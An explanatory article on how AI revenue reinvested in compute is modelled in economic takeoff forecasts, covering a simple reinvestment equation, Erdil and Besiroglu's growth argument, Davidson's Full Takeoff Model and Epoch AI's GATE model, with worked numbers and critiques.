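# Reinvestment of AI output into compute in quantitative models of economic takeoff

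## How income from AI becomes more computing power

Reinvestment of AI output into compute means using income from artificial intelligence (AI) to pay for the computing power and research behind further AI. Chips in a data centre run an AI system, customers pay for the work it does, and the owner spends part of the money on more chips and on research into better systems. The larger stock of chips then earns more. Since 2023, economists and AI forecasters have included this loop in quantitative models of economic takeoff, the period in which AI takes over much of the work that people do now and growth may speed up. The models differ considerably in size and conclusions, but most depend mainly on a few quantities that already appear in the simplest case, where one owner has one stock of chips.

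AI companies describe the loop in similar terms. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that revenue "funds the next wave of compute and innovation". Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's compute, measured by the electric power of its data centres, rose from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts, and its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures don't show whether revenue drove compute or compute drove revenue, and investors can fund chips before any customer has paid for them. Friar also wrote that more compute would have brought in customers faster, but nobody observed what would have happened with more compute.

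### Chips, training and inference

Compute means computing power, which modellers measure either as a stock of chips or as the number of operations the chips perform. *GATE*, a model of the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI (2025), uses Nvidia's H100 chip as a benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each dollar buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year.

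The owner can use the chips for training, which builds a model, or for inference, which runs it. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it at will, but every use of the model takes up inference compute. Chips lose their value quickly, because they fail or because newer ones make them uncompetitive. *GATE* puts this depreciation at around 30% a year.

### The equation for one owner

Write K for the value of a firm's chips and p for the income that each dollar of chips earns in a year. The firm spends a share s of that income on expansion, and this share is the reinvestment rate. It covers research as well as chips, but suppose for now that all of it buys chips. A fraction δ of the stock drops out of use each year. The change in the stock is then purchases minus losses:

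dK/dt = s·p·K − δ·K

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of the stock, s·p − δ.

Suppose a firm has $10 billion of chips that earn $8 billion a year, so p is 0.8. The firm spends 75% of this income, or $6 billion, on new chips, while 30% of the old stock, or $3 billion, wears out. It ends the year with $13 billion of chips, an increase of 30% (0.75 × 0.8 − 0.30). If the three rates hold, the firm earns $10.4 billion in the second year and ends it with $16.9 billion of chips. It has to reinvest 37.5% of its income just to replace the chips that wear out. If each dollar of chips earned only 40 cents a year, the firm would have to reinvest 75% to do the same.

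The remaining 25% of income has to cover electricity, staff and everything else. A firm can raise s above 100% for a while by borrowing or selling shares, but growth then depends on outside money because income from AI does not yet cover the spending on compute.

### Three kinds of growth

The example assumes that the next dollar of chips earns as much as the last. It may earn less, if the best customers are already buying, or more, if a larger stock allows the firm to train a model that customers will pay more for. To allow for both, let income vary as K to the power θ. The exponent θ is an elasticity: when compute rises by 1%, income rises by θ%. Income per dollar of chips now depends on the size of the stock, and the growth rate becomes

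s·a·K^(θ−1) − δ

where a is a constant that sets the level of income. The table starts the firm from the same $10 billion and the same 30% growth, and gives its annual growth rate at larger stocks for three values of θ.

| Stock of chips | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $20 billion | 12% | 30% | 39% |
| $40 billion | 0% | 30% | 49% |
| $100 billion | −11% | 30% | 65% |

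With θ at 0.5, growth slows until the stock levels off at $40 billion, where each dollar of chips earns 40 cents and purchases only replace what wears out. A firm that began with $100 billion would shrink towards the same level. With θ at 1, growth is exponential, meaning that it continues at a constant percentage rate. With θ at 1.2, growth is explosive, meaning that the rate itself keeps rising, and the stock in the equation becomes infinite after about eleven and a half years. No real stock of chips can become infinite, so something outside the equation, such as power supply or the number of chip factories, must eventually limit growth.

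In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) add a cost of deployment to the same equation. They find that the stock reaches infinity in finite time only if the exponent exceeds 1 and the stock starts above a critical level. In the example with θ at 1.2, that level is about $310 million. A firm with less than that in chips earns too little per dollar of chips to cover depreciation, so its stock shrinks.

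Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the same three regimes in the growth of algorithmic efficiency and call the middle one a knife-edge. An exponent of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but growth can look exponential for years when the exponent is slightly above or below 1. They also distinguish accelerating growth from growth that reaches infinity, because an elasticity can change over time. A firm may have θ above 1 for a while, then run short of some input and drop below 1 again, so that its growth accelerates temporarily but never reaches infinity.

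Taken at face value, Friar's figures put OpenAI's θ at almost exactly 1, since compute grew 9.5-fold and revenue about tenfold. But those figures measure compute in gigawatts, which understates its growth because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the growth of OpenAI's computing power at around fourfold a year, or sixteenfold over two years, which would lower θ to about 0.8. Even that estimate includes the effects of everything else that raised revenue in those years, such as better algorithms and the public's growing familiarity with chatbots, so the return to compute alone could be well below 0.8.

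### What better chips and algorithms add

The money buys physical compute and also funds research into algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Modellers therefore track effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. In *GATE*, the growth rate of effective compute equals the rate of algorithmic improvement, plus new purchases as a fraction of the existing stock, minus depreciation.

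Better chips increase only what new spending buys, whereas better algorithms make every chip the firm owns more productive. Suppose that new chips do 20% more per dollar than the old ones. The $6 billion in the worked example then buys what $7.2 billion bought before, and the stock grows by 42% instead of 30%. Now suppose instead that algorithms improve over the year until a task needs half as much compute. The $13 billion stock then does what $26 billion would have done at the start.

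A halving time of one year is within the range of 9 to 16 months that *GATE* takes from earlier studies, but the figure is far from settled. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the early training stage of small models, to tenfold a year for all methods together.

OpenAI reports gains from both software and hardware. Friar (2026) writes in *The Work Now Within Reach* that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves customers, which cut the cost of serving them by 20%. OpenAI's first in-house inference chip, Jalapeño, delivered 1.5 to 1.9 times the peak output per watt of the commercial systems it was tested against. The software gain applies to existing data centres, while the chip helps only as OpenAI installs it. Because an AI system did some of the software work, the loop also has a second path, through research, that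 needs no new chips.

Income does not rise in proportion to effective compute. If every firm finds the same improvement, competition lowers the price of AI work and customers keep much of the gain.

### Labour that money can buy

Growth theory included a reinvestment loop long before AI. An economy saves part of its output, builds machines with it, and produces more. In the standard account, this loop fades because machines need workers, and output cannot buy more people. In a common version of the theory, output varies as capital to the power 0.3 and labour to the power 0.7, so an economy that adds machines to an unchanged workforce has a θ of only 0.3.

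For most of history, rising output indirectly increased the supply of labour, as better farming fed larger populations. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that labour, capital and technology all grew as output rose over the last 10,000 years. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* dates the end of this link between output and population to roughly the last century, when women in most of the world began to have fewer children even as living standards rose.

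Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that AI able to substitute for human workers would close the loop again, since an economy could then accumulate labour as it accumulates machines. In their equation the number of workers L grows with spending on AI:

dL/dt = s·f·Y/c − δ·L

Here Y is output, s is the share of output that the economy saves, f is the share of savings that goes into AI, and c is the cost of an AI system that does the work of one person. Savings now buy both inputs, the exponents 0.7 and 0.3 add up to 1, and θ is 1. The economy grows at s·p − δ, like the firm, but p is now output per dollar of machines and AI workers combined.

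Erdil and Besiroglu estimate c at $15,000, from the price of chips in 2023 and a guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In the terms used above, this makes p about 1.5, against roughly 0.3 for the US capital stock in 2019. To grow 30% a year, the economy then has to save 20% of its output if depreciation is negligible, or 40% if depreciation is 30%. The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produces to grow as fast. The estimate also leaves out robots and any rise in chip prices caused by the extra demand, but Erdil and Besiroglu expect hardware to keep getting cheaper, with prices halving about every two and a half years.

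They use "explosive growth" for growth of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, above 30% a year. A steady 30% is very fast, but it is exponential. For growth that accelerates, their argument needs technology as well. Output can pay for research, and a new idea raises the productivity of every worker and machine at once. Research does get harder as it goes, and the degree of these diminishing returns is usually written β. In the US data that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on, research effort has to grow by about 3% for each 1% of growth in productivity, so β is about 3. Even so, they show, growth accelerates without limit if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by a little over 60%. Ordinary returns to scale would raise it by 100%, which leaves a wide margin. (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek later worked out the threshold for an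 economy of many sectors.)

All this assumes that AI can replace people nearly everywhere, a premise that Clancy and Besiroglu debate in *The Great Inflection?* (2023). Besiroglu argues that compute, unlike labour, grows in proportion to investment. Clancy replies that if machines do half the steps of inventing something very quickly, the other half still limit the pace. Displaced workers can move to those steps, but that only about doubles the pace. The remaining steps are a bottleneck, an input that limits total output because other inputs cannot easily replace it, and a bottleneck lowers θ as compute becomes plentiful.

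Besiroglu replies that output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. Clancy finds this hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when machines took over many tasks but US growth stayed near 2% a year. If AI could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu sees a 65% chance that growth would run at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade, while Clancy puts the chance at 10 to 20%. Much of this gap seems to come from uncertainty about how many tasks will be hard to automate, and for how long, which neither can measure.

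### Two meanings of "runaway"

People who worry about runaway AI growth may mean that the total explodes, or that one actor's share of it keeps rising, which is called divergence. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) shows how the two connect. If US output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. But if growth accelerates with size, and the countries neither trade nor copy each other, the larger one grows faster and the ratio rises without limit. Firms follow the same pattern in the table above, where, with θ at 1.2, an owner of $20 billion of chips grows at 39% and an owner of $10 billion grows at 30%.

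A firm that reinvests more of its income than its rivals gains share even when θ is 1 and the total doesn't grow explosively. The total can also grow explosively while shares hold steady, if the leader's methods spread quickly to everyone else through sale, copying, hiring or theft (technology diffusion).

OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute has risen recently, while growth in the total has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock of AI compute tripled, which raised OpenAI's share by about a third. The computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

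## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023)

The Full Takeoff Model simulates a world economy in which AI gradually takes over cognitive work, including the research that improves AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used it to estimate the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His median estimate was about three years. In the model, AI output funds compute only by growing the whole economy, and for most of the simulation, spending on compute grows mainly because of a schedule that Davidson chose in advance.

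A cognitive task here is any part of a job that a person does mentally or could do remotely, and each task is weighted by what it paid in 2020. AI "could automate" a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to use AI for it within a year and the world had enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it. Takeoff in this sense depends on what AI can do, and businesses may adopt it much later.

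### One step of the simulation

The central quantity is the effective compute in the largest training run anywhere in the world:

effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The software term is the number of operations that 2020 algorithms would need to match one operation with current algorithms. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, the largest public training run in mid-2022, for Google's language model PaLM, cost about $10 million and took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

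Each step of the simulation follows the same sequence:

1. The effective compute in the largest run determines which tasks AI can do. By default, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of cognitive tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP is enough for all of them.
2. If there are enough chips to run the AI, it replaces people on those tasks, and they move at once to the tasks that remain.
3. The world divides its capital, labour and effective compute among three activities: producing goods and services, hardware research and software research.
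4. Production generates income, hardware research raises FLOP per dollar, and software research makes algorithms more efficient.
5. Part of the income pays for new capital and chips, the budget for the largest run rises, and the next step begins with more effective compute.

The three activities have separate production functions, but all have the same form, as the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out. It contains a parameter ρ, which controls how well plentiful inputs make up for scarce ones. Suppose AI takes over a fraction x of all tasks. People then concentrate on the rest, and if AI merely keeps pace with them, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−x). AI can also do its own tasks in far greater quantity than people did. With unlimited AI, the factor becomes

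1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating 20% multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2. Beyond that, more AI doesn't help, because the tasks people still do are the bottleneck.

Physical capital, meaning machines and buildings, is another bottleneck. Davidson guesses that if AI did every cognitive task in unlimited quantity but physical capital stayed the same, world output would rise about sixfold, while hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. The corresponding bottleneck in software research is compute for experiments.

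Research has diminishing returns. On the default values, each doubling of cumulative research produces 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. These correspond to a β of about 0.2 for hardware and 0.8 for software, far below the 3 that Erdil and Besiroglu used for the whole US economy. The 1.25 figure is half of what image recognition data suggest, because Davidson expects slower progress towards general AI than on a well-defined benchmark. Hardware returns also fall towards zero as chips approach physical limits.

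If β for software is below 1, software growth becomes explosive once AI does all the research, even if nobody buys another chip. When accumulated research doubles, the same chips can run about 2.4 times as many AI researchers (2 to the power 1.25). The next doubling takes only twice as much work, so it takes less time. Growth keeps accelerating this way until compute for experiments runs short or returns get worse.

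### The effective FLOP gap

The two training requirements in step 1 differ by a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, and Davidson calls this ratio the effective FLOP gap. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the growth rate of effective compute.

There is little evidence on the size of the gap. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, which implies a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Language models also seem likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others.

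Comparisons of human brains suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger brain is associated with about 5 extra IQ points, so if the trend held, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. That increase corresponds to perhaps two orders of magnitude of training compute. Davidson's range for the gap is one to eight orders of magnitude.

A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, objects to this way of combining the evidence. The gap to be estimated is how much harder the most difficult economic task is for AI than the easiest, and the range of human ability at a single skill such as Go is weak evidence of that. The reviewer thinks the brain comparisons and the benchmarks each give a lower limit on the gap, so the estimate should use the larger of the two rather than an average. This seems right, and it would make the estimated gap wider and the predicted takeoff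 slower.

### The investor "wake-up"

In early 2023 the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, while AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to output. Davidson therefore expected spending to grow faster once companies, investors and governments "wake up" to what AI is worth. In the simulation this happens at a single moment, when AI could automate 6% of cognitive tasks, which on his figures is work worth about $3 trillion a year.

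The table gives the default growth rates before and after that moment. They compound continuously, so 22% means a doubling about every three years.

| What grows | Before wake-up | After wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | about 20% | 22% | 10% of GWP |
| Largest run's share of world compute | rises until 2030, then constant | about 75% | 10% |
| People and equipment in hardware research | 4% | 17% | 1% or 3% of GWP |
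| People in software research | 20% | 25% | – |

In the model, growth in world spending on compute rises only from 20% to 22% a year. The 20% follows from the *Takeoff speeds report*'s projection of a fivefold rise from 2022 to 2030. For the 22%, Davidson assumed that buyers would take every chip that factories could make, and looked for cases of industries expanding as fast as they could. He estimated 15 to 30% a year from the revenue of the chip manufacturer TSMC, 20 to 30% from munitions production in the Second World War, and 10 to 25% from the time needed to build a chip factory, then averaged the midpoints. Together with better chips, 22% growth in spending would raise the world's physical compute by around 60% a year, whereas the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The two figures cover different sets of chips, but the 22% default looks low.

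The ceiling of 10% of GWP is based on wages, which make up about 60% of world output. If AI did the work, its users might pay a comparable share to rent chips. The report reduces this to 10% to allow for other costs and for the chance that AI work is cheaper than human work. The ceiling is generous, worth about $10 trillion a year at the time, and the simulation usually reaches full automation before spending reaches it.

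Wake-up matters much more for the largest run's share of world compute. In 2022 this share was three or four orders of magnitude below 10%, a level that a run would reach by, for example, using 30% of the world's chips for four months. Davidson expects the cost of the largest run to rise about 400-fold by 2030, from $10 million to $4 billion, which would leave the share only one or two orders of magnitude below 10%. After 2030 the share stays constant until wake-up and then climbs to the ceiling.

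It is not entirely clear how fast the share climbs. Davidson describes the increase as about threefold a year but also gives a growth rate of 72%, which is only about twofold, and the full report contains both 110% and 75%. His estimates of total speed fit the twofold figure. At that rate, the effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year just after wake-up and about 2.5-fold a year once the share reaches its ceiling.

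The ceiling on hardware research spending is 3% of GWP in the full report and 1% in the summary. Faster spending growth also takes years to have much effect, because progress depends on all the research done so far. If annual growth in hardware research spending suddenly jumps from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. Davidson concedes that this may be too cautious, since investors who had just recognized AI's potential might double the research budget at once.

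### Which spending responds to AI's earnings

The Full Takeoff Model resembles the one-owner equation, with world output in place of the firm's income and s as the share of output that goes to compute. The simulation calculates output, but s follows the schedule in the table whether or not the previous round of spending made a profit. The model has no AI companies that earn revenue and decide how much of it to reinvest. Davidson notes that the extra money after wake-up could come from companies that reinvest their revenue or from outsiders impressed by demonstrations, but he models neither in detail and calls the result "hacky assumptions". In *GATE*, by contrast, investment is the solution to an optimisation problem that includes adjustment costs for building up compute quickly.

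The part of spending that follows output does respond. If AI raises the growth of world output from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run also grows 4 percentage points faster. Once wake-up is over and the largest run has reached its maximum share of compute, this spending grows 26% a year instead of 22%, so AI's contribution to output explains less than a sixth of the growth. The loop gets stronger near the end of a typical simulation, when output doubles in under a year and its growth adds far more to spending than the schedule does.

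Higher output also speeds up the accumulation of machines and buildings, and some of this capital goes into hardware research. But the number of researchers grows at a preset rate regardless of AI revenue.

### From 12 years to 5

Davidson began with a toy model in which people invest more in AI but nobody uses it for work. For a gap of four orders of magnitude, the rising share of world compute covers one quickly, and growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year covers the other three, so takeoff lasts about 8 years. The full simulation, still without automation, takes about 12 years because it includes more obstacles. For example, new chip designs take time to reach production, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress. When AI does the work it is capable of, takeoff shortens to about 5 years.

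Automation therefore saves about seven years, partly because higher output pays for more compute and partly because research goes faster. Davidson doesn't report how much each contributes, but some of his other results give a rough idea. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the effects of automation and rising human investment in a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks. Automation begins to matter for software and FLOP per dollar when AI does about 25% of cognitive tasks, but it begins to matter for spending on compute only at about 45%, when much of the takeoff is already over.

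The growth rates point the same way. The table gives median doubling times, in years, from simulations with many different parameter values.

| Years before full automation | World output | FLOP per dollar | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The doubling times can be used to divide the acceleration among its sources, because growth rates add and spending rises one for one with output. Between ten years and two years before full automation, the growth rate of output rises by about 26 percentage points, that of FLOP per dollar by 35, and that of software by 34, so higher output accounts for a little over a quarter of the total. One year before full automation, it accounts for about 15%. If the same proportions held for the fall from 12 years to 5, higher output would explain between one and two of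 the seven years.

This calculation is rough because each median comes from a different simulation, some of the faster research is due to extra people hired after wake-up, and AI researchers run partly on chips that higher output paid for. The estimate for output is also probably too high, because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it across the economy. Running the simulation with spending that doesn't depend on output would settle how much the loop through output matters. Until someone does that, the most likely reading is that takeoff in this model is fast mainly because AI speeds up research, and that this loop is a smaller effect that arrives late.

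### The range of results

All these figures come from a single set of best guesses. To allow for uncertainty, Epoch AI, which had written the code, ran a Monte Carlo analysis, repeatedly drawing the parameter values at random. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the results of 10,000 draws. The median takeoff lasts 2.9 years. Of the simulations that reach full automation by 2100, a tenth have a takeoff shorter than 0.8 years and another tenth have one longer than 12.5 years.

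The median is lower than the best-guess run's 5 years for two reasons. First, some draws imply that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's cognitive work, which was plainly false. Replacing these draws reduces the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3, which shortens takeoff to about 4 years. Second, the analysis includes the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff by about another year. In such cases, AI is already doing much of the research by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. Takeoff measured on research tasks alone has a median of 4.3 years because the count starts earlier.

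Davidson also ranked the parameters by their effect on the length of takeoff. The training requirement for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the effective FLOP gap, how well research can proceed in parallel, and the returns to software research. None of the seven most important parameters is a growth rate of spending. Doubling the speed at which he assumed investors react should therefore change the forecast less than doubling the width of the gap in orders of magnitude.

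After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept the median at 3 years but widened the range. He estimated a 10% chance that takeoff would take less than 0.3 years, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years. Ordinary delays in deploying AI, moving workers and collecting data would tend to slow takeoff.

The model also produced dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The median was 2043 in Davidson's summary and 2045 in the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which gives a slightly longer takeoff of 3.6 years. These dates were early for 2023. Bio Anchors, the forecasting framework by Ajeya Cotra that Davidson extended, gave 2053 with the same assumptions about training requirements. By late 2026, forecasters generally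 expected AGI much sooner than Davidson's medians.

In Davidson's model, an earlier AGI date implies a faster takeoff. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the median AGI date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. A lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap between the compute needed for partial and full automation. The largest training run also still uses only a small part of the world's chips at that point, so developers can expand it quickly.

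### Odd results and missing tests

Some of the model's behaviour seems implausible at first. Raising the training compute needed for the hardest cognitive tasks from the default 10³⁶ FLOP to 10³⁹, while keeping the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³², makes investors in the simulation "wake up" about two and a half years sooner, even though nothing about early AI has changed.

The cause is a formula in the code that calculates the requirements for easy tasks from only the requirement for full automation and the effective FLOP gap. Widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to seven therefore also stretches the spacing of tasks below 20%, which reduces the compute needed for 6% automation about tenfold.

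The formula has some justification, since if hard tasks turn out to be widely spaced in difficulty, easy ones may be too. But the evidence about the hardest tasks may be irrelevant to the easy ones, in which case the early wake-up is just a side effect of the code. With a formula that ties the easy tasks to the 20% level, the wake-up date does not change, and takeoff in this example lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6.

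A related result is that a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner if the requirement for AGI stays the same. Davidson presents this as a real trade-off. With a wide gap, moderately capable AI arrives early and has more time to speed up research before the final stage. This holds when only the gap changes, but other things may change with it. For instance, if AI struggles to take over the harder half of a job, it may also be a poor substitute for the remaining human researchers. Takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later in the simulation if the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, ρ in research falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and extra running time can't make up for a smaller training run. The trade-off therefore depends on whether the causes of a slow takeoff also hold back research, which the simulation can't determine.

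The draft reviewer's more basic complaint was that nobody had checked the model against the past. Starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years would have been better than no test, though imperfect because the parameters already reflect that decade. The reviewer also expected reality to differ substantially from the model. A new training method or prompting technique might bring full automation within a few years, and an index of algorithmic efficiency would not capture such a change.

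### One world economy and no rivals

The Full Takeoff Model contains no competing firms or countries. Its three production functions describe the whole world, and it doesn't track who owns compute or whether the same developer carries out the largest training run each year. The largest run's share of world compute may rise from a tiny fraction to 10%, but this doesn't represent divergence in the sense of one owner pulling ahead. The model also leaves out technology diffusion, since every software improvement is available everywhere at once.

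The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses concentration outside the simulation. A faster takeoff leaves less time for methods to spread, so a lead of a few months could turn into a large advantage in capability. It also describes a scenario in which one large buyer makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's chips and trains a model with 100 times the compute of any before it. If the gap is small, that purchase alone could take AI from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The simulation's equations cannot determine whether a rival would outbid the buyer or could copy the trained model afterwards.

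## Epoch's GATE model (2025)

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a simulation of the world economy in which spending on AI depends on what AI will eventually be worth. Davidson used a preset schedule for most of the growth in compute spending, whereas GATE solves for the spending path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time. With the default settings, that path begins with about $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, nearly a quarter of gross world product (GWP), and world output grows by 23% in 2027. Epoch AI doesn't believe the growth figure and warns against treating any of the model's numbers as precise predictions. GATE is more useful for tracing which assumptions lead to such numbers.

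### From a dollar to effective compute

The model divides each year's output among five uses: consumption, ordinary machines and buildings, AI chips, research on chips, and research on algorithms. Suppose that a dollar goes to chips. At 2025 prices it buys 10¹⁸ operations a year. The world's stock of effective compute, C, then changes as follows:

dC/dt = g·C − δ·C + I·H·S

The first term is algorithmic progress, where g is the growth rate of software efficiency. The second is depreciation, with δ at 30% a year. The third is new chips, where I is their list price, H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of new chips performs, and S is software efficiency, which starts at 1 in 2025. By default, software efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year, so it doubles in about a year. By then, about a quarter of the dollar's chips have failed but the rest do twice as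 much useful work, so together they do the equivalent of about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a year.

The evidence for the depreciation rate is thin. *GATE* bases the rate on the lifespan of the 18,688 graphics processors in Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These processors lasted 2.8 years on average, but replacements from 2017 often lasted more than three years.

In practice, adding a dollar's worth of chips costs more than a dollar, because factories and specialised suppliers can't expand overnight. GATE represents this with an adjustment cost, so that total spending on chips is

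spending = Q/(χ·a·H) × [(1 + a·I·H/Q)^χ − 1]

Q is the physical stock in operations a year, so I·H/Q is the year's purchases as a fraction of that stock. The timescale a determines how fast the stock can grow before costs climb. Its default is two years, based on a sample of 635 chip-factory projects that took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. The exponent χ determines how steeply costs climb. Epoch AI uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary machines and buildings, and argues that it must be higher for chips because their supply chain is harder to expand. The default is 4, which gives these costs:

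| New chips in a year, as a share of the stock | Spending per dollar of chips at list price |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1.34 |
| 30% | $2.31 |
| 100% | $10 |
| 200% | $39 |

Under GATE's default formula for adjustment costs, even replacing the chips that wear out costs more than twice their list price. At high rates of expansion, buying twice as many chips takes about sixteen times the spending. For the tripling of the world's AI compute in 2025, the formula gives a cost of about 18 times the list price, far more than buyers actually paid, which suggests that the default costs rise too steeply. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, complained that it gives too little justification for the form of these costs. Despite them, the model's recommended spending runs into the trillions, so the value it assigns to extra compute must be enormous.

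Heat also limits usable compute. If Q is the physical stock of compute and L is the most computation the planet can sustain in a year, usable compute is Q/(1 + Q/L). This is half of Q when Q equals L, and it approaches L as Q grows. The default for L is 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, roughly what the best chips possible with current technology could do with 1% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. The simulation starts with a stock of around 10²⁸ operations a year, so the heat limit has almost no effect on the early results.

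The dollar could also go to research. The growth rate of software efficiency is

g = k · R^λ · S^(−φ) · (remaining headroom)

where R is annual spending on software research and k is a constant that fits the equation to current progress. With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only 10%. With φ at 0.32, each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by 20%. The headroom term falls from 1 to 0 as software approaches a ceiling, by default 10,000 times its 2025 efficiency. Chips follow the same equation, but each doubling slows progress by only 5%, and the ceiling is 100,000 times the 2025 level.

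### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE treats all training as a single continuous run, and more training extends the range of tasks that AI can do. Extra inference compute can partly make up for too little training, as when a model reasons for longer or tries a problem many times. By default, it can replace at most about a 300-fold increase in training compute, which takes 100,000 times more inference compute.

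If X is training compute after this adjustment, the automation share is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(X/X₀) / log(X₁/X₀)

The share of tasks automated stays at 10% until X reaches X₀, then rises by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in X until it reaches 100% at X₁. The default for X₁ is 10³⁶·⁵ operations, and X₀ is about six orders of magnitude lower, a distance that corresponds to Davidson's effective FLOP gap. The largest training run at the start of the simulation used 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with the maximum help from inference, that is about 1/200 of what is needed to automate any new tasks.

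Epoch AI chose the starting value of 10% mainly to make the value of computing in the model match the share of gross world product that the world has spent on computing. The figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI has taken.

How much work AI does on a task depends on the inference compute available for it. GATE measures this work in "digital workers", each of which does as much of the task as one person. The easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations a year per digital worker, an estimate based on early programs for recognising printed characters. The hardest need 10²⁴, based loosely on the human brain. A dollar of 2025 chips could run a thousand digital workers on the easiest tasks, while a single worker on the hardest would need $1 million of chips. This is much more cautious than Erdil and Besiroglu's figure of $15,000 per AI worker, although better chips and algorithms lower GATE's cost during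 the simulation.

If a task calls for ten times more training than the current model has had, GATE lets inference make up the difference, but each digital worker then takes 100 times as much compute to run. Training a larger model takes more compute at first but reduces the compute needed for every later use. GATE divides its compute between training and inference based on this tradeoff.

### From automated tasks to output

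On tasks that AI can do, people and digital workers are perfect substitutes. On the others, only people count. GATE combines the amounts of work on all tasks, Tᵢ, into total effective labour T, and then combines T with the stock of machines and buildings K:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

Here Y is world output and A is the general level of technology, which stays constant. The parameter ρ works as it does in Davidson's model, with lower values meaning stronger bottlenecks. Its default is −0.65, which Epoch AI took from published estimates of how easily economies replace one input with another.

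GATE's equations imply a ceiling on output for any given share of tasks automated. The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of output without automation, assuming that AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity and the stock of machines and buildings stays fixed. It covers two cases, one in which workers move immediately to the remaining tasks, which is GATE's default, and one in which they never move.

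| Automation share | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 70% | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 1.17 |
| 90% | 45 | 10 | 6.0 | 1.35 |

Golub's main objection to this part of the model is that ρ never changes. AI that now does routine work for experienced professionals may later supervise or replace them, so how well people and machines complement each other is likely to change during the period the model covers. Golub also finds "digital workers" a misleading term for something an economy accumulates, because anyone can start or stop copies of an AI model at will. The economy instead accumulates chips and algorithms.

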